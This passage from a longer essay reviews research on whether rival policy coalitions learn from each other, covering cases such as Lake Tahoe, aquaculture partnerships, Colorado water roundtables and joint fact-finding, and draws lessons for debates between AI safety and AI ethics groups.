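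Lange suggests that the small role of science may count against the data hypothesis, since there was so much quantitative evidence about the plan. But the case is a weaker test than this suggests, because the hypothesis requires data that both sides accept, and some participants did not even know the data existed. One member of the timber coalition complained that nobody had quantified anything since the plan began. The plan also set aside ten areas, totalling more than 1.5 million acres, for trying out new methods of management. The agencies never completed this programme, so although the dispute was about a natural system, it produced fewer experiments than it could have.

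The spotted owl dispute shows why the hypothesis includes theory as well as data. The government protected the owl's habitat, but the owl's numbers kept falling. Three members of the timber coalition who opposed the protection plan treated the decline as evidence that the plan had failed. One environmentalist concluded that everyone had underestimated the barred owl, a competing species, and that the spotted owl might survive only if people kept removing barred owls. All four accepted the decline but disagreed about its cause, so better owl counts would not have settled the dispute. Similarly, two people might accept a model's test score but disagree about whether it reflects real ability or leaked test questions.

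The interviews fit the conflict hypothesis better. Three environmentalists told Lange they had become more open to other views once the threat to the forests had receded. One could accept the science on thinning only "after the roar of the chainsaws had quieted". Another needed years to trust the Forest Service enough to align his advocacy with the research. The timber coalition still faced a threat, because timber sales never reached the level the plan had predicted. Half of the environmentalists revised a policy core belief, compared with one of the five members of the timber coalition.

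This suggests that conflict can be moderate for one coalition while it is intense for the other. But a simpler explanation is that the environmentalists had largely won, so concessions would do them little harm. Lange's interviews cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Lange inferred that the conflict had eased but did not measure it, and the interviewees were recalling beliefs from more than 20 years earlier. Under either explanation, a coalition that has just lost a fight over an AI bill is unlikely to be receptive to its rival's evidence.

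### Can policy core beliefs change too?

The ACF's founders expected learning to affect mainly secondary beliefs. A Danish dispute over pharmacies is the best-known exception. *Advocacy coalitions and pharmacy policy in Denmark* (Larsen, Vrangbæk and Traulsen, 2006) uses documents and interviews to follow the debate from 1996 until the government deregulated part of the distribution of medicines in October 2001. One coalition wanted the state to control the sector, and the other wanted full liberalisation. Over these years, participants generally became less favourable to market-oriented reform, a change in their policy core beliefs.

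Larsen and colleagues attribute the shift to two causes. First, technical matters began to influence people as the discussion moved from the principle of reform to specific proposals. Second, Danish political norms led politicians to take pharmacists' concerns seriously, which made a modest reform more legitimate than a radical one. Only the first is clearly learning in the narrow sense, because politicians who deferred to pharmacists may have learned from them or may simply have thought it improper to overrule them.

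The Danish case makes more sense if policy core beliefs contain factual claims as well as values. Lange, summarising earlier ACF research, separates normative policy core beliefs, which reflect what people value, from empirical ones, which concern how a problem and its possible solutions work. The empirical ones are easier to change. Support for a free market in medicines may reflect a general preference for markets, but it also depends on a forecast that patients in small towns will still be able to get their prescriptions. A detailed proposal makes such forecasts specific enough to check.

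For this reason, the checklist's question about secondary beliefs should not by itself rule out a dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for applying consumer protection law to each use of a model is a policy core belief, but part of it is a claim about what existing law can cover, which lawyers could test against particular cases. The dispute may become easier to investigate once a legislature is considering a draft bill with definitions and penalties to examine.

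### Does working together bring beliefs closer?

Karimo and colleagues' survey left open whether climate organisations choose like-minded partners or become more alike by working together. Kammerer and Ingold tried to separate these explanations in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination* (2025), using data on Swiss climate policy from 2004 to 2022.

The researchers identified each organisation's partners from three rounds of surveys. To measure its beliefs, they scored its submissions to public consultations from about the same times for agreement with seven policy core beliefs and with various policy instruments, such as a levy on motor fuel. In each period, they counted two organisations as having similar beliefs if the pair was among the most similar quarter of all pairs. They then fitted a model that simulates how organisations change their ties one at a time between surveys, to estimate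 which tendencies best reproduced the observed changes.

Kammerer and Ingold found that organisations with similar beliefs were more likely to coordinate later. They found much less support for the idea that coordination leads to shared beliefs. Direct coordination between two organisations had no detectable effect on whether they came to share beliefs (estimate −0.47, standard error 0.66). They did find an indirect effect (estimate 0.24, standard error 0.07). If organisation A coordinated with B, and B shared C's beliefs, A tended to come to share C's beliefs too. They conclude that coordination and shared beliefs reinforce each other. That fairly describes the indirect effect, but readers could easily take it to mean that two partners will grow more alike, which the results do not support.

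The type of belief mattered less than the ACF suggests. Agreement on instruments predicted coordination about as well as agreement on policy core beliefs did. Kammerer and Ingold suggest that years of negotiation over instruments may bring organisations together and eventually draw their policy core beliefs closer. That would support starting with technical details, although they did not trace this sequence in particular organisations.

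The study provides only limited evidence about learning between rivals. Its model does not separate partners in the same coalition from partners in opposing ones, so some of the convergence may have been between allies. Organisations may also adjust their consultation responses because they know officials will read them. Similarity is measured relative to other pairs, so two organisations could enter the top quarter without changing their positions if other pairs drifted apart. Finally, Swiss politics is unusually consensual, and opponents there often have to work together.

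American evidence gives less support to the idea that contact changes beliefs. *Coevolution of Networks and Beliefs in U.S. Environmental Risk Policy* (Henry, Dietz and Sweeney, 2021) used data from 1985 and 2000 on people and organisations concerned with environmental risk, and found a strong tendency to choose like-minded partners but a relatively weak tendency to learn from them. In both studies, shared beliefs led to cooperation, but it is much less certain that cooperation leads people to share beliefs. A joint project between AI safety and AI ethics groups could therefore go well without changing either group's opinions.

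### Whose ideas do organisations adopt?

Rival coalitions mostly interact in public debate, where each side can see what the other supports. Leifeld and Brandenberger (2024), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates*, used newspaper reports to study how organisations responded to one another in the German debate over how to pay for pensions as the population aged. They collected 6,704 statements that 245 organisations made between 1993 and 2001 for or against 69 proposals, such as raising the pension age or subsidising private savings.

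They tested for three patterns, which they call bonding, bridging and repulsion. In bonding, an organisation follows its close allies. A trade union that has agreed with a charity on many proposals becomes more likely to support the next proposal the charity supports. In bridging, an organisation takes up an idea from outside its own circle. The union becomes more likely to support a proposal if many of the organisations discussing it are in favour and have agreed with the union on at least one other matter, even if none is a close ally. In repulsion, an organisation takes the opposite side from its enemies. If the union has repeatedly disagreed with an employers' association, it becomes more likely to support proposals the association opposes.

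Leifeld and Brandenberger measured each pattern from the statements that organisations had made before a given day, and gave more weight to recent ones. For bridging, they calculated a proportion:

*bridging* = (weighted statements that take the same position, from organisations with at least one earlier agreement) ÷ (weighted statements about the proposal from all other organisations)

This number is higher the more an organisation's past partners in agreement dominate the discussion of a proposal. For each day, Leifeld and Brandenberger compared the statements organisations made with the 33,810 they could have made (245 organisations times 69 proposals, for or against). They allowed for organisations' tendency to repeat themselves, the popularity of some proposals, and differences in how much organisations talk to the press.

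All three patterns made a matching statement more likely. The estimates were 0.27 for bonding, 0.27 for repulsion and 0.13 for bridging, though Leifeld and Brandenberger emphasised the direction of the effects more than their size. On this evidence, organisations picked up ideas from beyond their allies even while reinforcing their differences with opponents.

The debate became polarised shortly before the 1998 election, and from that year the effect of bridging was often too weak to distinguish from zero. Bonding and repulsion were less consistent before 1997. The conflict hypothesis would predict these changes at the upper end of the scale, but they don't test its prediction for the lower end, where rivals are supposed to ignore each other because they don't care enough.

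Some of this isn't learning in the narrow sense. An organisation that backs a proposal because its enemy opposes it has learned its enemy's position, but nothing about pensions. Bridging is closer to cross-coalition learning, but the ideas might come from a distant part of the same coalition. Newspaper statements are also weak evidence that an organisation has changed its mind.

Even so, the results help explain why ideological sorting, which Bristow and colleagues fear in AI policy, would matter. Bridging depends on earlier agreement about something, however minor. Suppose a safety group and an ethics group both support legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Each then has some reason to take the other's next proposal seriously. If people came to divide into the same two camps on every AI question, they would have no such agreements left to build on and would only follow their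 allies and oppose their enemies.

### What remains untested

Weible and Nohrstedt report that, in a 2009 review of ACF studies, the conflict and forum hypotheses had been tested most often and the natural-systems and broker hypotheses least often. They also say that learning is the part of the framework that most needs better theory and measurement. The later studies described above add evidence mainly on conflict and the use of scientific information.

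Testing the natural-systems hypothesis would require comparing disputes about natural systems with otherwise similar disputes about social ones. No single study of forests, fracking or climate policy can do this, because each of these disputes mixes natural and social questions. People who argue about forests, for example, disagree about how owls live and about how towns will fare without a sawmill. A dispute over a language model might provide a better test, because researchers could compare how opponents respond to evidence about what the model does with how they respond to evidence about how companies will use it.

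The evidence about brokers is thin and somewhat discouraging. In the German pension debate, ministries and other government bodies were supposed to mediate between employers and unions. Leifeld and Brandenberger found that they followed allies and opposed enemies less than other organisations did, as mediators might. But they were also less likely to take up a proposal when doing so would have helped bridge the two sides. Leifeld and Brandenberger suggest that government bodies wanted to avoid appearing captured by interest groups, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. If they are right, officials may learn from the coalitions' evidence but avoid showing it in public. To find out, researchers would have to ask legislators and their staff what they believed before and after hearing the evidence, then check whether the bill changed.

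## Which features of a forum go with learning?

A policy broker usually needs a forum where the coalitions can meet. Over the past few decades, American governments have set up many standing groups in which businesses, campaigners, officials and scientists work out a policy together, an approach known as collaborative governance. Researchers have asked members of these groups what they learned and what the meetings were like, to find out which features go with learning.

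### Adversarial and collaborative subsystems

Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, divided policy subsystems into three ideal types. In a unitary subsystem, one coalition dominates and its opponents are too weak to threaten it. In an adversarial subsystem, rival coalitions compete, and each works almost entirely with its own allies. In a collaborative subsystem, the coalitions still disagree but have enough common ground to negotiate and sometimes work together. Weible expects the types to differ in other ways too:

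| | Unitary | Adversarial | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where coalitions seek decisions | One or two friendly agencies or committees | Any court, legislature or agency that might favour them | The same places, plus groups that decide by consensus |
| Typical policies | Benefits for the dominant coalition | Coercive rules with winners and losers | Voluntary or flexible measures that offer each side something |
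| How people treat scientific uncertainty | They exploit it for political gain | They exploit it for political gain | They admit it and adjust policy as evidence comes in |
| Learning between rivals | None | Low | High |

In an adversarial subsystem, a coalition would mostly use a scientific study to attack its opponents or to justify a decision it had already made. Weible calls this the political use of information. Scientists become valuable allies there, and therefore prominent opponents of the other side. In a collaborative subsystem, the coalitions would be more willing to let the same study influence the decision, even if they disliked the result.

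Weible derived these expectations from earlier theories and did not test them on new data. Some also follow almost directly from the definitions, because a collaborative subsystem is defined as having moderate conflict, and the ACF already predicts more learning when conflict is moderate. If rivals do learn more in collaborative subsystems, the meetings may be the cause, or the conflict may have eased for some other reason and made people more willing both to attend meetings and to listen. The difference matters for planning a forum because organisers can arrange meetings but have little control over how bitter the wider dispute is.

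### Lake Tahoe

Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, let researchers compare the same subsystem before and after it became collaborative. Conservationists and businesses had fought for years over how to protect the lake, whose famously clear water was becoming cloudier. A conservationist told High Country News (1996) that the dispute had been "one of the most bitter environmental battles in the country". By then, the casinos around the lake supported a fee for day visitors, which they had once opposed, and bonds for erosion control. In the summer of 1997, according to McDavitt, politicians from every level of government met interest groups and residents there to discuss the lake's future.

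Weible and Sabatier (2009), in *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change*, compared questionnaires that people involved in Tahoe's water policy had completed in 1984, when the subsystem was adversarial, and in 2001, when it was collaborative. They tested whether collaboration brings rivals' beliefs closer together and leads people to base their proposals more on scientific evidence and less on values, as its advocates often claim.

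The results support only the claim about convergence. By 2001, the rival coalitions had moved closer on some beliefs about the lake and what to do about it. But participants were no more likely than before to rely on science-based beliefs when they supported a policy proposal.

Rivals in a forum can come to agree because they have negotiated, got used to each other or discovered a common interest, without giving any more weight to evidence. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that a forum can settle technical disputes. The casino owners, for example, had realised that weekend crowds of day visitors discouraged people from staying longer. That new belief moved them towards the conservationists, but they could have learned it from their own hotel bookings.

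An important strength of Weible and Sabatier's design is that they compared what people believed at two dates, whereas most researchers who study forums ask people once whether they have changed their minds. But the surveys were 17 years apart, and there was no comparison with a similar lake where the coalitions stayed adversarial, so nobody can tell how much the collaboration contributed. The worsening water might have brought the coalitions together anyway. Some of the people involved in 1984 had probably retired by 2001, so part of the convergence could come from newcomers with different views.

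### Fish farms

Marine aquaculture, the farming of fish and shellfish in the sea, has caused a similar dispute. Supporters want the United States to produce more of its own seafood, while critics worry that farms pollute coastal waters, spread disease and let farmed fish escape and breed with wild ones. Several American states and regions have created partnerships in which officials, fish farmers, scientists and sometimes environmentalists discuss research and regulation.

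Leach, Weible and colleagues (2014), in *Fostering Learning through Collaboration*, surveyed 121 participants in ten of these partnerships. They found that between 56% and 87% of participants had experienced two kinds of learning, acquiring knowledge and changing a belief. Participants who had acquired new knowledge were more likely to change their opinions on scientific or policy issues. Leach and colleagues think this challenges the idea that new information mainly reinforces what people already believe.

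That seems to contradict the fracking surveys in Colorado, where most people reinforced their existing positions. The forum may explain the difference, since the people in the fracking dispute were not all members of a joint partnership. The wording of the questions probably explains part of it too.

*Learning and Belief Change in a Collaborative Policy Subsystem* (Vince, 2010), an earlier analysis of nine of the partnerships by one of the aquaculture researchers, gives the wording of the questions. To measure general learning, the researchers asked people how far they agreed that the partnership had improved their understanding of other stakeholders' perspectives and of the science, regulation and economics of aquaculture. To measure belief change, they asked whether people had changed their opinion on "any scientific or technical issues" or "any significant policy issues", at least partly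 through the partnership. Of the 110 people who answered, 61 (55%) said they had changed their opinion on at least one such issue.

This is a low bar. Someone who had changed their mind about how fast one parasite spreads would count, even if their view of fish farms stayed the same. The questions also don't cover the direction of the change. A fish farmer who thought even less of a regulation after hearing officials defend it would count too, without having accepted a point from the other side.

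About a third of the people whose learning Vince compared, 34 of 109, belonged to partnerships that included no environmental critics of aquaculture. In those partnerships, 53% of people reported changing an opinion, compared with 57% where critics took part, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People evidently learned a good deal from officials, scientists and other fish farmers, so these figures are weak evidence of how often rival coalitions learn from each other.

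### Fairness and trust

Leach and colleagues found that participants gained more knowledge in partnerships where they thought the procedures were fair and the other participants trustworthy. Diverse participation also went with greater knowledge.

Vince looked separately at what predicted general learning and what predicted belief change, and found only two factors with a strong influence on both. The first, which Vince called effective facilitation, combined three statements: that at least one respected participant mediated conflict, that the process treated everyone fairly, and that discussions were civil. The second was whether people thought the members needed each other. Vince measured this by asking whether a solution had to satisfy everyone, and whether progress would stall for years if the partnership broke up.

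Trust and the presence of critics also influenced general learning, but had no comparably strong influence on belief change. The conditions that help people learn information may therefore not be enough to change their minds. A safety researcher might trust an ethics researcher and learn from them how an audit for discrimination works, without revising any opinion about AI. The safety researcher may be more likely to revise an opinion if both need the same result, for instance because a regulator will not adopt a test that either side rejects.

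Among the nine partnerships, the Shellfish Aquaculture Regulatory Committee in Washington State had the lowest average scores for general learning, facilitation, trust and mutual need. Its average for general learning was 0.40 on a scale from −2 to +2, while Maryland's Aquaculture Coordinating Council had the highest, 1.16. Interviews with the committee's members also revealed an unusually hostile atmosphere. An especially bitter local dispute, rather than the committee's meetings, could have lowered all four scores at once, in which case a better facilitator might have made little difference.

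### Different beliefs or different employers?

*Diversity, Trust, and Social Learning in Collaborative Governance* (Siddiki, Kim and Leach, 2017) uses data from ten aquaculture partnerships to study diversity in participants' beliefs and in the kinds of organisation they come from. It also distinguishes cognitive learning, meaning gains in knowledge, from relational learning, meaning better relations between participants.

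They found more relational learning in partnerships whose members held more varied beliefs, and less in those whose members had more varied affiliations. Trust strengthened the benefits of varied beliefs for both kinds of learning. It also reduced the harm varied affiliations did to relations. The researchers suggest that people from different sectors or professions may struggle with each other's jargon and culture and be slower to trust one another.

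An organiser choosing whom to invite could easily confuse diversity of profession with diversity of opinion. A panel of a company engineer, a professor, a civil servant and a campaigner can look balanced even if all four think that catastrophic risk is the most important problem in AI. Its members would have the difficulty of working across professions without the benefit of hearing a different view. For a forum whose purpose is learning, four academics who disagree about catastrophic risk could be a better choice.

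Better relations are useful, but they are not learning in the narrow sense. Siddiki and colleagues advise participants to expect relational learning, but not necessarily cognitive learning, to increase gradually as a partnership continues. A forum's members could therefore become friendlier over several years without learning much more about the subject.

### Colorado's water roundtables

After a severe drought in 2002, Colorado began a statewide study of its water supply. A 2005 law created nine roundtables, one for each of the state's eight river basins and one for the Denver area, with a committee to link them. The roundtables brought together people who wanted water for cities, farms and the environment. In 2013 the governor ordered the state's first water plan, and the roundtables contributed to it until it was finished in 2015.

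*Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes* (Koebele, 2017) analyses 40 interviews with people involved in this process. One interviewee thought both sides had become slightly more realistic. Supporters of new water projects had to accept that a project could not go ahead until they addressed its environmental effects. Environmentalists were having to consider that they might not be able to protect every mile of every stream. If the interviewee was right, each coalition had learned something about what was feasible, although this is one person's impression of what others had come to believe.

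Koebele then surveyed the 341 members of the roundtables and the linking committee in 2016, and 111 answered at least some of the questions. They said how far they agreed that their own group made decisions by consensus, encouraged face-to-face interaction, welcomed different types of information and gave people ample opportunity to deliberate. People who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the others, so Koebele combined all four into a single measure of "institutional features".

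Koebele measured learning with five statements about what people had gained from the process: a better understanding of water as a physical resource, of water law, of other people's values and needs, and of what was politically feasible, and better preparation for similar processes in future. Respondents scored two points for strongly agreeing with a statement, one for agreeing and none for any other answer, so totals could range from 0 to 10. The average was 6.19.

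A statistical model then estimated how well several factors predicted this score. Koebele reports the results as β, the number of standard deviations by which learning rises when a factor rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.)

| Factor | β |
|---|---|
| Preference for collaborative decision-making | 0.31 |
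| Institutional features of the group | 0.26 |
| Strong leader | 0.02 |

People who rated their group's institutional features one standard deviation higher scored about 0.6 points higher on the ten-point learning scale, and those whose preference for collaboration was one standard deviation stronger scored about 0.7 points higher. The 0.1-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so the survey doesn't show that people's attitudes mattered more than the forum. The effect of a strong leader was too small to distinguish from zero. Together with gender, these factors accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how much people said they had learned.

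Koebele did find signs that leadership matters in combination with participants' attitudes. Having a strong leader went with more reported learning among people who rated their group's features highly, and slightly less among people who rated them poorly. The same pattern held for people who liked and disliked collaboration, respectively. Koebele suggests that people who are hostile to the process may resent a leader who pushes them to collaborate. But neither pattern was statistically significant when the model included both, so these findings are tentative.

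Combining the four features also means nobody can tell which of them matters. A consensus rule might be essential, or it might add nothing once people are meeting and talking. Koebele thinks a process may only need to be collaborative enough overall, which organisers could achieve in different ways.

Koebele also found that members of the same roundtable were no more alike in how much they said they had learned than members of different roundtables. This makes it hard to attribute the differences in learning to the roundtables, because if some had been much better for learning than others, scores should have clustered by roundtable. Perhaps organisers ran all the roundtables in much the same way. In that case, the link between features and learning comes mostly from people who attended the same meetings but described them differently, and those who thought better of the meetings also said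 they had learned more.

A similar doubt applies to the preference for collaboration. Koebele describes it as innate, but measured it 11 years after the law created the roundtables. One statement in the measure was that reaching agreement takes more time than the outcome is worth. Someone who had learned a lot would have good reason to reject that statement, so the preference may be partly a result of learning.

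### The limits of asking participants

People in Colorado and in the aquaculture partnerships rated both the forum and their own learning, often in the same questionnaire, so a participant who enjoyed the meetings may give high marks to everything. In Colorado, people who reported more learning were much more likely to think the process had improved water planning (a correlation of 0.64). Koebele takes this as evidence that learning leads to policy change, but general satisfaction would produce the same correlation. Koebele also acknowledges that people may exaggerate consensus and learning because both sound admirable. Answers to the questions about consensus and learning clustered at the positive end of the scale.

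The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. About two-thirds of the Colorado members did not respond, and those who thought the roundtables a waste of time were probably less likely to fill in a survey about them. The survey of the nine aquaculture partnerships in Vince's analysis had a higher response rate, 68%, and included former as well as current members. But it still left out anyone who refused to join. A forum for rival coalitions would need to reach people who refuse because they think talking to their opponents is pointless or gives them legitimacy.

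In the Collaborative Governance Case Database (2020), the researchers describe a partnership whose membership narrowed over time. A state legislature created it in 1998, with support from fish farmers who wanted more say in regulation. It brought together the industry, state agencies and academics. Participation fell from more than 20 people to between 11 and 15, and the researchers lowered its inclusiveness score from 4 out of 5 to 2. Members mostly credited their learning to hearing different viewpoints and to frank discussions, but most of the fish farmers said they coordinated mainly with other producers. The partnership's purpose was to develop the industry, so the most committed opponents of fish farming may have had little reason to attend.

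The studies also have few comparison groups. All ten aquaculture partnerships were collaborative, as were all nine Colorado roundtables, so neither project can show whether people learn more in a collaborative forum than in a court case or a legislative hearing. Lake Tahoe is the only case here that includes an adversarial period, and its results were mixed.

Organisers can still make some use of this evidence, since fair procedures, civil discussion and time to deliberate are worth having anyway and are unlikely to prevent learning. But the surveys are a poor basis for predicting that a forum with these features would change the minds of people in AI safety and AI ethics, especially those who would prefer not to attend.

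### Does uncertain science help or hinder learning?

Leach and colleagues found that participants in the aquaculture partnerships gained more knowledge when the available science was uncertain, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This appears to contradict the ACF's data hypothesis, which links learning between rivals to evidence that both accept.

They may have had more to learn. Leach and colleagues were also surprised to find that people with less technical competence gained more knowledge. Both results make sense if people who start out knowing the least learn the most. This would not refute the ACF hypothesis, which is about accepting evidence across a political divide, not about how much people learn.

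Koebele, drawing on the aquaculture research, offers a different explanation. An open question gives people a reason to share what they know, while settled science leaves them little to deliberate about. This fits Weible's account, in which coalitions in an adversarial subsystem fill the gaps in the evidence with their own beliefs and use them to frighten the public or discredit their rivals, while those in a collaborative subsystem admit that they don't know and try to find out. The data hypothesis might therefore be correct for adversarial disputes and wrong for collaborative ones, but the aquaculture data cannot settle this because they include no adversarial forums. Koebele (2018), in *Integrating collaborative governance theory with the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, argues more generally that the relationships in the ACF may change under collaborative governance.

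The cause could also run the other way, with learning making people more aware of uncertainty. A newcomer might assume that biologists know how often escaped salmon breed with wild ones, and discover only after several meetings how little evidence there is. Vince's analysis measured uncertainty by how serious a problem participants considered the lack of good science for decisions about fish farms, averaged across each partnership. If Leach and colleagues used a similar average, their result comes from comparing only ten partnerships, and one or two unusual ones could have produced it.

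Even if the result is sound, it may not conflict with the ACF, because "uncertain" can mean that nobody knows the answer or that people cannot agree on how to find it. The data hypothesis is mainly about agreement on methods. Two people may have no idea how many wild salmon carry genes from farmed fish, yet both accept that genetic tests on a large enough sample would give the answer, which makes the question uncertain but analytically tractable. In other disputes, each side rejects the other's methods, so a new study will not change either side's mind.

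Weible proposes that a question's tractability depends partly on the experts who study it. He calls the extent to which experts share theories and methods "analytic compatibility", and suggests using their academic disciplines as a rough measure of it. A question may look intractable because the coalitions rely on experts with different training. In AI, for example, a computer scientist might want to measure a model's behaviour over thousands of automated trials, while a sociologist might want to observe how people use it at work. Each could regard the other's evidence as irrelevant, even if they were equally unsure of the answer.

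Rivals therefore seem most likely to learn from each other about open questions that they agree on how to answer. One example could be whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher might make opposite guesses but still agree to search the training data for copies of the questions, or to test whether the model's score falls when the questions are reworded.

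## Does it help when rivals gather the evidence together?

Even when opponents agree on how to answer a question, each side may distrust a study that the other has paid for. Joint fact-finding is meant to avoid this problem by having opponents choose a study's questions, experts and methods together, usually before a government agency makes a decision. The partnerships in Colorado and the aquaculture industry met for years to discuss policy in general, whereas participants in joint fact-finding try to produce a particular piece of evidence.

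### How joint fact-finding works

*A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007) describes the procedure and how it went in a dispute in Maine. In the early 1990s, some residents of four towns in the Androscoggin River valley blamed the local paper mill for what they believed was an unusual number of cancers. Others feared for the economy, because the mill employed about 35% of the region's workers. Neither side had scientific evidence.

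The process starts with a convener, usually the agency with the legal power to decide. The convener brings in a neutral facilitator, who finds out which groups have a stake in the dispute and whether a joint study would help. Each group then picks its own representatives. In Maine, the state's environment department convened the process and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for it, since many people would not have trusted a study funded by the mill.

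Next, the parties turn their worries into questions that research can answer. In Maine, some wanted to know whether the towns had more cancer than the rest of the state, while others wanted to know what was causing it. They were able to agree on the first question thanks to the help of one member, who had experience in epidemiology and represented groups that wanted to study causes.

The parties also choose the experts. The Maine group struggled to do this because some candidates had not fully disclosed information relevant to their neutrality, but it eventually found an epidemiologist everyone accepted.

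The parties and experts then agree on data and methods before anyone knows the results, which makes an unwelcome answer harder to reject. They also decide beforehand what to do if the data conflict. Once the results are in, the experts change their assumptions one at a time to see which affect the conclusion, and report what remains uncertain.

Finally, the parties need to know what the findings will commit them to. The convener normally keeps its legal power to decide, so the findings do not bind it. Karl and colleagues want the convener to promise in writing that it will accept a statement from the group and answer for any decision that departs from the group's recommendations.

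The Maine group followed most of this procedure and still did not settle the dispute. Its members could not agree on what the epidemiologist's results meant, and neither could the outside reviewers they consulted. The group published a range of interpretations and never established whether the towns had a cancer cluster or whether the mill had caused one. Karl and colleagues nevertheless count the case as a success, because the towns learned to work together and started programmes to reduce smoking and screen for disease. These are real benefits, but joint studies are meant to settle factual disputes. Susskind also founded the institute that supplied the facilitators.

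A company can afford more experts than a residents' group, so equal representation may not mean equal influence. In a dispute over flood control on the Guadalupe River in California, conservation and fishing groups faced the US Army Corps of Engineers and three local agencies. The agencies paid for the facilitators and a technical consultant, but the facilitators and consultant answered to the whole group. Both sides also nominated experts to a technical subcommittee, which reported within seven months, and the parties then agreed on a plan. This arrangement settles who pays and who directs the work, but it cannot give a small organisation the staff to check a complicated model. An expert on its own side, like the one in Maine, can therefore be as valuable as a neutral one.

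### Oil tankers in Prince William Sound

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress then required oil companies to fund a citizens' council to oversee the industry's operations there. The council's contract guaranteed its independence from the companies. *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, still described "continuing dissension and mistrust" in the programme.

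By 1995 the parties disagreed about how well existing safety measures worked, including the tugs that escorted loaded tankers, and about which new ones to adopt. According to *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* (Merrick, van Dorp and colleagues, 2002), earlier safety studies had pitted one expert against another. But the citizens' council and the shipping industry had already drafted and funded a study together, on how to tow disabled tankers, according to *Community Involvement Versus Big Oil* (2000) by Devens, who was the council's executive director.

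Five shipping companies, the council, the state environment department and the Coast Guard formed a steering committee. They hired one team of experts, which included Merrick and colleagues, instead of each hiring their own. The committee set the objectives and insisted on data from the sound itself, because worldwide accident records might not apply there.

The team calculated the chance of an accident by adding up the following product over every situation a tanker might be in and everything that might go wrong:

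*chance of the situation* × *chance of a failure in that situation* × *chance that the failure leads to an accident*

A situation might be a large tanker in high wind with a fishing boat nearby. The team simulated 25 years of traffic and weather in five-minute steps to find out how often each situation arose. There were too few real accidents to estimate all the other numbers from, so the team asked experienced captains, pilots and engineers to compare pairs of situations that differed in one respect, such as whether there was ice in the water, and say which was more likely to end in an accident and by how much.

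The committee met with the team every month. Members questioned the assumptions and found mistakes, such as traffic rules that the team had programmed incorrectly. Merrick and colleagues say that nobody pressed them to change a result merely because they disagreed with it.

The team estimated that collisions in and near the port of Valdez, mostly with fishing boats, made up about 60% of expected accidents. People around the sound had generally believed that the most likely accident was a tanker running aground in one of two narrow passages, but the team put such groundings at only about 15%. Few fishing boats were big enough to pierce a tanker's hull, so collisions with them would spill little oil. But the escort tugs, which everyone thought of as protection, were big enough, and a tug returning to port could hit the next tanker coming out.

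The committee accepted the results unanimously and published the report as its own. Its members also agreed that the sound needed an ocean rescue tug, and the industry deployed one in 1997. The political scientist George Busenberg, quoted by Merrick and colleagues, reported in 1999 that all ten participants he interviewed thought the committee had come to understand the technical side of maritime risk better.

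This is a stronger example of learning than most survey results from collaborative partnerships, because people revised specific beliefs and then acted on the new ones. But both sides seem to have shared the mistaken belief about groundings, so neither had to admit that its opponents had been right. Rivals probably find it easier to correct a mistake they share. The main account also comes from the consultants who did the work, and nobody seems to have recorded what committee members believed at the start.

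The agreement did not guarantee a good study. In the National Research Council's *Conclusions and General Comments* (1998), reviewers the committee had invited praised the study's ambition and its close contact with citizens, but judged that it did not meet their standards of "clarity and support for conclusions". The National Research Council examined only the methods, so the results may still have been correct. Merrick and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the time and money to estimate the uncertainty in their figures. Unlike the reviewers, committee members had spent months watching the team correct its errors, which gave them a reason to trust the results. They may also have become less critical of a study they had helped to make.

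The companies shared confidential data on condition that the council's four representatives kept some of it from the public and even from the rest of the council. Devens reports that some members of the public criticised the council for agreeing to this. Agreeing gave the team more evidence, but it meant that most citizens had to take their representatives' word for the results.

The study cost roughly $2 million, which is a lot for a citizens' group but far less than the estimated $2.2 billion cost of Exxon's clean-up. The companies did not base every decision on the findings. The team had found that the existing tugs could save a disabled tanker in the narrows near Valdez, but the companies still accepted a proposal for two more powerful ones, which cost the firm that built them $30 million.

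### Air pollution and the Health Effects Institute

Opponents can also agree on someone to check an existing study. In 1993, Harvard researchers published the Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 Americans for years and compared death rates in more and less polluted cities. After allowing for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. In 1995, a study of a much larger group recruited by the American Cancer Society also linked fine particles in the air to higher mortality.

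Both studies became central to a 1997 dispute over national limits on fine particles. Tighter limits would be expensive for industry, and outsiders could not check the calculations because the researchers had promised to keep participants' health records confidential. The EPA says that it, Congress and industry all asked the Health Effects Institute to re-examine the evidence. The EPA and motor vehicle makers both fund the institute.

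The institute gave the job to a team that had not worked on either study. In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. They then tested whether the results held up under different statistical models. The audit addresses the suspicion that the original researchers made mistakes or invented data, and the model tests address the suspicion that they chose a convenient model.

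The audit found errors. In the Six Cities data, for example, the original researchers had left out some of the participants' follow-up time. Correcting this added 928 person-years of observation and 14 deaths, but barely changed the results. The reanalysts reproduced almost all of the original figures, including the 26% difference, and the link between fine particles and mortality also held when they tested other models.

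After that, it was hard to argue that the Harvard researchers had simply miscalculated. It is less clear how many critics changed their minds about pollution. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years*, industries that relied on fossil fuels pushed back against the findings, but many later studies confirmed them and governments tightened their guidelines. Those new studies of other people were needed because a reanalysis of the same people could not rule out that the cities might have differed in some way nobody had measured.

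Some opponents also still objected to the data being confidential. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes how critics in Congress and at the EPA attacked the work as "secret science". Krewski's team had seen the records, but these critics still could not. As in Prince William Sound, letting a few trusted people see private data satisfied some opponents but left others suspicious.

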